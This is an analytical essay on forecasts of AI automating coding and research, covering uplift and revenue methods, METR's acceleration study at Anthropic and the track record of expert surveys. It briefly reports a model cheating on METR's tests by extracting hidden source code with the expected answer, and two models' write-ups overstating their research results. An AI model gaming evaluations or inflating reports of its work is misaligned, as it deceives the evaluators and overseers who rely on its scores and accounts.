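The simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers, and the team published Kokotajlo's estimates for each. He thought AI was making engineers at leading companies 2 times as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. He put the doubling time at 5 months. The wait is then

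$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} = 5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 5 \times 4.25 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

which takes us from August 2026 to May 2028. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
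| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 8 months | 4.2 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Target is 10x | 3.2 | 16 months | December 2027 |
| Target is 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Target is 100x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |

Raising the target fivefold, to 100x, delays the forecast date by only a year. This low sensitivity to the target is the method's main advantage over time horizons. Today's uplift affects the date more, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026.

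Kokotajlo's 5 months also rests largely on reports from Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, put their uplift at 1.25x. Seven months later, the figure was 4x. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the model behind the second figure was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them but, as the team points out, this would affect the doubling time only if the exaggeration grew. The two surveys are weak evidence of whether it did, because they covered different groups and averaged the answers differently.

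One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to setting any target for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers. The reader argued that a company with no programmers gets nothing done unless the AI can work without them, and wanted evidence about independent work instead. The reply was that AI is taking over coding bit by bit, and that uplift is a reasonable sign of how much is left. This seems right while AI is taking over more of the same kind of work. It would fail if the last few per cent of the job, such as deciding what the software should do, were of a different kind, because uplift could then stay at 10x or 20x for years.

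### Revenue, and three methods that agree

The third method treats the leading AI company's revenue as a sign of how capable its models are. The AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capabilities, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The team expected revenue growth to slow, so they assumed it would be five- to sevenfold a year. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. In a hypothetical example where that is 30 times today's revenue, sixfold annual growth would reach it in about 23 months.

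Another reader trusted revenue least of the three, because adoption and generous financing can raise it even if capability does not improve. The team accepts that revenue also depends on a company's profit margins and on how much computing it devotes to customers, and tried to allow for both in their guesses.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but the methods are far from independent, because the same person chose the inputs for all of them and all feed into the same model of how AI research speeds itself up. The team writes that they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but that unconscious bias was still possible.

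The full model gives earlier dates than the simple one because it lets AI accelerate its own development, which shortens the doubling time along the way. Each author then adjusted the result by judgement. These were their dates for an Automated Coder in August 2026:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
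| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, and the dates in the last column are forty years apart. Lifland gives a 10% chance that AI will still not have automated coding in the autumn of 2070. He leaves this much room for mistakes in the model because he thinks he was right to be cautious before. The team's 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than automated coding, in December 2028. He chose 2030, which he now thinks was closer.

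### How the dates have moved

In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began but had moved to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and his co-authors' medians were later still. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the team expected less help from AI before that point. Every update since then has moved the dates earlier.

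| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier than in December |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Kokotajlo's TED-AI: November 2028 |
| November 2026 | No separate date | No separate date | SAR likely in 2027; TED-AI 35–65% likely before 2028 |

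The November 2028 date for TED-AI comes from a reader who looked up Kokotajlo's forecasts on the project's website and noticed that Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was a month later, though that stage is supposed to come first. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence soon after TED-AI. If it comes about a year after an Automated Coder, as his earlier settings implied, his August date for the Automated Coder would put superintelligence at the end of 2028. The August model would put it somewhat later, because it allows time for companies to retrain their AIs before they benefit from new algorithms.

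All the team's dates since August assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. The team hadn't been clear about this before, and some members had been forecasting on that assumption while others had barely considered it. The dates are not predictions of what will happen if governments or companies hold back AI development, which the team is urging them to do.

### The November 2026 update

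The last row of the table comes from METR's investigation of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, published on November 5, 2026. METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 they had been gaining about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

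METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause, and the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this to estimate AI's own contribution. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and they attributed 80% of it, or about 0.7, to AI, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation puts the speedup from AI alone at 1.24 to 2.6 times.

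Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. He had also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%. All the authors now think one will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's forecast has changed the most, since his August median for the easier Automated Coder was 2030.

The team estimated the new date in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does gave late 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff report gave mid 2028. The team also ran the full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of those reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. When the team also required a 1.2-fold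 speed-up in May, the dates were later.

The February date is the least trustworthy. The model had given a very low probability to the futures that the team kept. When events match only such unlikely futures, the model may be wrong in ways that affect all its later predictions. The team looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind about how much they meant. He argues that METR ruled out training compute as a major cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more experimental compute. By one published model, doubling the growth of that compute would raise the overall pace of progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI.

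He also doubts that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers as much as they report, which was up to 12 times in informal polls. His own earlier calculation needed a factor of 7 to explain the acceleration. He calculates that at 7 times, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and suspects that the researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use current models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3. That figure excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the total uplift must be higher, but it's hard to see how it could be close to 7.

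### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The index that METR studied at Anthropic is a company version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. ECI deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Old models took easy tests and new models take hard ones, but enough models in between took both for statisticians to link them. Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

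$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an index value of 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. Scores on a few benchmarks are then enough to give a new model an index value, and the formula predicts its scores on the others.

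Only differences between scores on this scale are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by arbitrarily assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In August 2026 the best model scored 161, and the index was rising by 15 points a year. At that rate it would reach 200 in early 2029, but a score of 200 doesn't correspond to human ability or any other particular level.

Epoch AI could try to put people on the scale by giving them the same tests, but the result would depend on which tests it chose. A careful adult with no mathematical training would do well on a benchmark of elementary questions, such as counting the mugs in a photo, and get almost nothing right on a benchmark of research mathematics. No single value of $C$ would fit both scores. The formula fits AI models because a better model tends to be better at most benchmarks. It fits people badly, and comparisons between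 people and models even worse, because different tasks are hard for each. Such an index also covers only abilities that have benchmarks, so a model's score could rise by 50 points without the model getting better at remembering last month's work.

ECI can therefore show whether progress is speeding up, but it is a poor measure of how much further AI has to go. The AI Futures Project uses ECI as the horizontal axis of its model, but sets the point that counts as an Automated Coder from its own estimates of uplift, revenue or time horizons. On its August figures, ECI would be at about 180 points in November 2027, Kokotajlo's median, if it kept rising at the same speed. The 180 is derived from his forecast, so it is not independent evidence for it.

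### Do benchmark gains carry over to whole jobs?

METR gives three reasons why an AI with an 8-hour horizon couldn't take over every job with an 8-hour day. The tasks in its tests suit a newcomer, whereas most employees rely on knowledge of their own workplace. The tasks also come mainly from software and related fields. Finally, they are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

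METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of office work is a hundredth of the 40 hours for software, it is 24 minutes. If it doubles as fast as the software horizon, it will reach a working year in the summer of 2030, two years after software. If it doubles half as fast, it will get there in the spring of 2034. AI reaches a broad threshold such as TED-AI only when it can do every kind of work the threshold includes, so the software trend alone isn't enough to tell whether that will happen in 2028 or 2034.

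The newest measurements include some of this messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding answers that a program can check. This works for code and mathematics but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

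In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

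Epoch AI's test covers only one task, and a method that took human researchers many attempts is hard to match. The result is also compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because AI could be speeding up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the new ideas. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to supply the ideas too, and Epoch AI's test is more direct evidence of whether AI can do that than any coding benchmark.

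The AI Futures Project's own records also showed measures of real work lagging behind benchmarks. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the project's estimate, coding uplift had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted for that date, when the combined score for all its predictions was 65%. Benchmarks and data centres made up much of that score. The project replies that it has since concluded uplift was lower in 2025 than it had assumed, which accounts for part of the shortfall. It adds that AI companies' revenue, which customers pay for actual use, is now higher than the scenario predicted.

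People who expect a slower transition often accept that AI will soon automate AI research but dispute the next step. In the AI Futures Project's model, getting from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI takes more of the same research. The sceptics reply, in Tadepalli's summary, that this step depends on things outside the AI company, such as data about other kinds of work. An AI researcher can test an idea overnight on the company's own computers, but an AI learning to run a hospital has to wait for patients. Tadepalli finds this plausible but isn't sure. He adds that METR's report has no bearing on it, because METR looked only at AI research. Lifland thinks that including the need for such data would make his dates "a bit" later.

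Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on November 27, 2026 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*), has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. This is a different event from the superhuman researchers Lifland expects 13 years earlier, in 2027, and presumably includes the automation of physical work. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and his co-authors give TED-AI, a similar milestone, a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. So for roughly the same event, their probabilities differ by a factor of two or three and their deadlines by a year. Erdil is a sceptic only by the standards of this debate, since the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put full automation of labor in 2116.

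Patel moved closer to Lifland's view that month. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or further. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

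AI's results in mathematics are good evidence for the first of his two dates, because much of AI research also consists of hard reasoning followed by a quick test. They are weaker evidence for the second, as they were for Alexandr Wang's forecast, because most experts' work takes longer to check than a proof. If METR's staff began to find AI-designed tests useful, that would be a better reason to believe the 2030 forecast than AI proving another famous theorem.

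## How accurate the forecasts have been

Most of the dates forecast for broad thresholds are still in the future, but many of the dates forecast for narrow milestones have passed. The oldest large set of forecasts that people have scored for accuracy covers the 32 tasks in AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

### The 32 tasks of 2016

Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a well-funded lab could develop an AI to do it within a year. Nobody can observe what a lab could have done, so a forecasting researcher who graded the list in February 2023 counted a task as achieved only if someone had publicly shown an AI doing it. To allow for the year of development, the researcher compared results up to February 2023 with the chances respondents had given for early 2022, five and a half years after the survey. By this rule, AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, compared with about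 nine implied by the median answers.

The right total could hide many wrong guesses about individual tasks, so the researcher also calculated a Brier score. If $p_i$ is the chance that respondents gave task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if AI achieved it and 0 if not, the score is

$$B = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} (p_i - o_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. Respondents had given dates for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, and the researcher rounded down to the last of these that had passed. A task with a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 counted as a 10% forecast. The table compares the experts' score with those of altered and random forecasts.

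| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The experts' median dates | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| A 50% chance for every task | 0.25 |
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.26 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |
| Random choice of 10%, 50% or 90% | 0.36 |

Moving all the dates in either direction made the score worse, so the experts had no obvious bias towards optimism or pessimism. Shuffling the dates made it much worse, so they had some idea of which tasks were easier. Still, 0.21 isn't impressive. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that AI turned out to achieve, would also have scored $0.31 \times 0.69 \approx 0.21$, although nobody knew that share in 2016.

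About 70% of the experts' total penalty comes from six tasks that were counted as 10% forecasts but that AI achieved. Rounding to 10% exaggerates these errors, since the actual forecasts for early 2022 would usually have been somewhat higher. The researcher found that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly than expected at games and robotics.

A single disputed task can change the score noticeably. The researcher decided that AI had not yet written a high-school history essay that would get high marks, because the published attempts had received poor ones. Counting the essay as achieved raises the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.24. A member of AI Impacts also questioned the Python task, in which the system would be "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples. They thought this wording ruled out language models, which have read plenty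 of sorting programs in training. The researcher took the phrase to cover only what the system receives when given the task. The researcher first counted the StarCraft II task as achieved, then reversed the decision because DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the very best.

Scott Alexander graded the same list for Asterisk, using only the dates by which experts gave AI a 50% chance of success. He counted 11 tasks as achieved, the same tasks plus the essay. He found that experts had been too early on six tasks and too late on six. The only result outside their 90% range was Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would win by then. Alexander called their accuracy "mind-boggling".

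### The same questions in 2022

Alexander no longer admired the forecasts after the next survey. AI Impacts asked mostly different researchers the same questions in the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed. The judges who helped with the grading in Asterisk ruled that ChatGPT achieved five tasks that respondents had placed between four and ten years away. Respondents also expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had already met that condition in 2019.

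AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the 2022 median forecasts and none later. This count is somewhat biased, because so soon after the survey a task forecast for 2027 could not yet have come late. The more serious error is that respondents had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of coming as early as they did. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks also barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

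Alexander suspects that researchers have a sense of how many years away a task of a given difficulty ought to sound, and give roughly that number whenever someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later. It should have moved six years if researchers were repeating the same number of years, and not at all if they were predicting dates and there had been no news. If he is right, the 2016 result looks partly like luck, because the habit of putting moderately hard tasks five to ten years away happened to give good answers that year and terrible ones in 2022.

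Several tasks that the graders marked as unmet in 2023 have changed since.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-marked history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 in Alexander's grading |
| Matching the top students in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| New theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, at least in part |
| Beating the best StarCraft II players | 2020 | 2025 | Unmet in 2023 |
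| Beating the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Folding laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Unmet in 2023 |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam papers, on which the best student had scored 90. The 2016 respondents had given AI a 10% chance of reaching this level by 2031. They had also given it a 10% chance by 2026 of both coming up with and proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets only the second requirement, which is the harder one.

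The early conclusion that experts were unbiased was premature, because a grader in 2023 could not have known that the mathematics forecasts were decades too late. The missed dates for games are less informative than they look, because the forecasts were about whether a lab could win, and no major lab seems to have tried seriously to win at Angry Birds.

### Forecasting tournaments

People with a record of good forecasts did no better on mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for the following June. One benchmark was MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the exam questions in 57 subjects from Barnett's list, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Steinhardt had thought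 the forecasters bold for expecting MATH scores to pass 50% by 2025, but Google's Minerva model passed 50% three years sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems with gold-medal scores.

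One such miss proves little, since events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But three other benchmark questions in the tournament, including MATH and MMLU, had also resolved by then, and AI progressed faster than expected on all three. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. The same improvement in language models led to all four misses, so they aren't independent. But they suggest that the general forecasting skill superforecasters had shown on elections and wars was not enough to anticipate that improvement.

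### The 2025 survey

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in 2025. Around the start of the year, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where things would stand at the end of the year. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Participants could add an 80% range to each forecast, and the last column gives the share of these ranges that contained the result.

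| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
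| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly due to chance. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors nearly cancelled out in the combined median.

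Some participants guessed low on Cybench because they expected companies to avoid advertising high scores in hacking. On SWE-bench they may have relied too much on the usual pattern, in which scores that start climbing quickly soon approach the maximum. The figures in the results column are also somewhat uncertain, because the RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven problems and the OSWorld tasks changed during the year.

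The revenue forecast was the worst, too low by almost half. The survey's starting value was out of date because it used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even with the correct figure, many participants would have guessed too low, because they expected revenue to double or triple and it grew 4.8-fold. Participants overestimated public concern about technology, however, expecting 2% of Americans to call it the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

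Even people who thought about AI a lot and had high expectations for it predicted test scores better than they predicted what customers would pay or what voters would worry about. Epoch AI suggests that one reason is that there is little data on real-world effects, so forecasters have less of a trend to extend.

### Early and late dates, equal scores

Half of the participants in the 2025 survey expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, under the strict "every task" definition. That is 17 years earlier than the median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. If these participants expected HLMI soon because they understood AI better, they should have predicted the benchmarks more accurately than those who gave later dates.

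The early and late groups' scores on the five benchmarks did not differ significantly. The early group averaged −0.014 and the late group 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time.

The two groups made different forecasts. On FrontierMath, for example, people with early dates tended to predict higher scores. But results were above the overall median forecast on some of the five benchmarks and below it on others, so neither optimists nor pessimists had a consistent advantage. People can also expect HLMI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards HLMI. Both could predict the same score for next year and still disagree about HLMI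 by decades.

Since the survey's forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median forecast for HLMI was 2030, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that this would "naively" put the world on track for HLMI in 2030. The same reasoning, applied to the forecasters who expected HLMI later, supports a later date equally well. The 2025 benchmark results were about as likely under either view, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and, by Bayes' rule, neither group has much reason to change its forecast.

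Three members of the project's staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are good results, but they cover only the staff members who agreed to have their names published. The three tended to do worst on SWE-bench and RE-Bench, where they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

### How long a task by the end of 2026?

One forecast of time horizons looked likely to be too low even before the survey closed. In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

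Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings. Over a little more than eight months, that is one doubling every seven months, which is the long-run rate since 2019. The experts seem to have extended that long-run trend rather than the faster recent one.

By November the forecast was almost certainly too low. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best models could complete tasks of about a working week with a 50% success rate. In April the best 50% horizon, about 12 hours, was eight times the best 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the best 80% horizon is now around 5 hours. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach 8 hours around February 2027. The experts' median date for 8 hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028.

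People closer to the work made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, forecast in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours, a working week. Seven weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative (Cotra, 2026).

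She also cautioned against taking any of these numbers too literally, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was that wide because METR's tests contained few tasks hard enough for the model. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, so two honest graders could judge the same forecast about this model differently.

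### A Millennium Prize Problem

The same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026.

This was a decent forecast by its Brier score, which is $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$ because the event happened. But the proof came surprisingly early, which the question for 2040 doesn't measure. If the experts thought the proof equally likely in every year until it came, a 60% chance over about 15 years means a 6% chance per year, since $0.94^{15} \approx 0.4$. That adds up to roughly 8% from the first survey, in the summer of 2025, to November 2026. Most of them probably expected AI to improve over time, so their real probability for such an early proof would have been even lower.

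Giving a chance of 8% or less to an event that then happened is a miss similar to the one on the Olympiad medal, and it was also in mathematics. Forecasts made in 2016, 2021, 2022 and 2025 underestimated the speed of mathematical progress. But the forecast dates for laundry and video games were too early, and the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench was too high. This record supports moving forecasts earlier for problems with checkable answers, but not taking a few years off every date.

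### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* is unusual because it includes dated predictions of developments leading up to superintelligence. The team grades these predictions by pace, where 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

The first grading, in February 2026, covered the predictions for 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the measurable things were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The separate results differed a lot:

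- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the team had published, which contained an error.

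The team got 65% by averaging the results by category, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%.

The scenario's takeoff lasts all of 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from about $21/0.65 \approx 32$ to $33/0.65 \approx 51$ months after publication, or from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

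In August 2026 the team's estimate rose to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the rise may have come from the team dropping older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly. Most of the events the scenario describes for mid-2026 had not happened. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects into one, and the public was paying much less attention to AI than the scenario predicted.

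Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on one measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress. Their calculation relies on METR's findings at Anthropic, which outsiders can't fully check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

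Time horizons suggest the opposite. In February the team wrote that, at the scenario's pace, the 80% horizon would reach about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. Reaching that from the 5 hours estimated above would take between four and five more doublings.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks even METR's figures overstate AI's abilities. He compares them with data OpenAI and Google have published on tasks their own staff give to AI. He uses scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale for September 1. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). METR did not measure the 26.7-hour figure, and it looks too high, but a horizon of 5 hours would still be 25 times OpenAI's. Some of the gap may come from staff requests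 that were impossible or badly described, which METR's tasks leave out.

Whether *AI 2027* is on schedule depends on the measure. It was about right on revenue, too fast on software benchmarks and public attention, and very far ahead of the horizons that Naam found in real work. A pace of 70% to 90% is a fair summary of the predictions that the authors chose to include. Extrapolating that pace to the rest of the scenario would be risky, because the later stages depend on AI speeding up research, and the evidence about that is the hardest to check.

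### Scoring a forecast before its date

Nobody can yet grade the broad forecasts this way. Most have median dates in the 2030s or later, though a few, such as Musk's for 2025, have clearly expired. Even when the dates arrive, each broad threshold will provide only one outcome to check, whereas the 2016 survey provided 32. People will also disagree about whether some of the thresholds have been reached.

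The early part of a forecast can be checked first, but it reveals very little about the forecast's accuracy. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median expert gave their weaker kind of HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. If it had not arrived by then, that forecast gets a squared-error penalty of $0.1^2 = 0.01$, while a sceptic who gave it a 1% chance gets 0.0001. The difference is only about 0.01, and both were almost certain to score well whatever they believed about 2040.

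Revisions to a forecast can be checked before the outcome is known. Forecasters who use all their evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds. If someone says 10% today but is sure to say 20% next year, they should say 20% now. If a good forecaster starts at probability $p$, the squares of their later changes should add up, on average, to $p(1-p)$ by the time the answer is known. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25, or 25 changes of ten percentage points each. Someone who moves by ten points every month for five years makes 60 such changes, which suggests that they are overreacting to the news.

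By this standard, the AI Futures Project's record is mixed. Kokotajlo's dates for automated coding moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they have not drifted steadily in one direction. The project also gave specific reasons for the changes. For example, it attributed the shift in early 2026 to newly tested models and faster measured growth in horizons. But moves of a year or more within a few months are large for someone whose median is two or three years away. To apply the test properly, forecasters would have to publish their probability for the same date every few months, and most publish only a new median.

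Anyone can also check today whether forecasts are consistent with each other. AI Impacts' respondents failed this test when they put full automation of labor decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Failing shows that at least one of the two dates is wrong, but not which one, and forecasters who pass can still be wrong about every date.

Until a forecast's outcome is known, the best way to test it is by its intermediate predictions, provided that they come with probabilities. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That hit rate of 48% would be poor if the authors had been 90% sure each time and excellent if they had been choosing long shots, but the predictions came without probabilities, so we can't tell which. Kokotajlo's August model gave November's speed-up a chance of less than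 4%. If METR is right about the speed-up, the model failed a test within three months because it forecast progress that was too slow.

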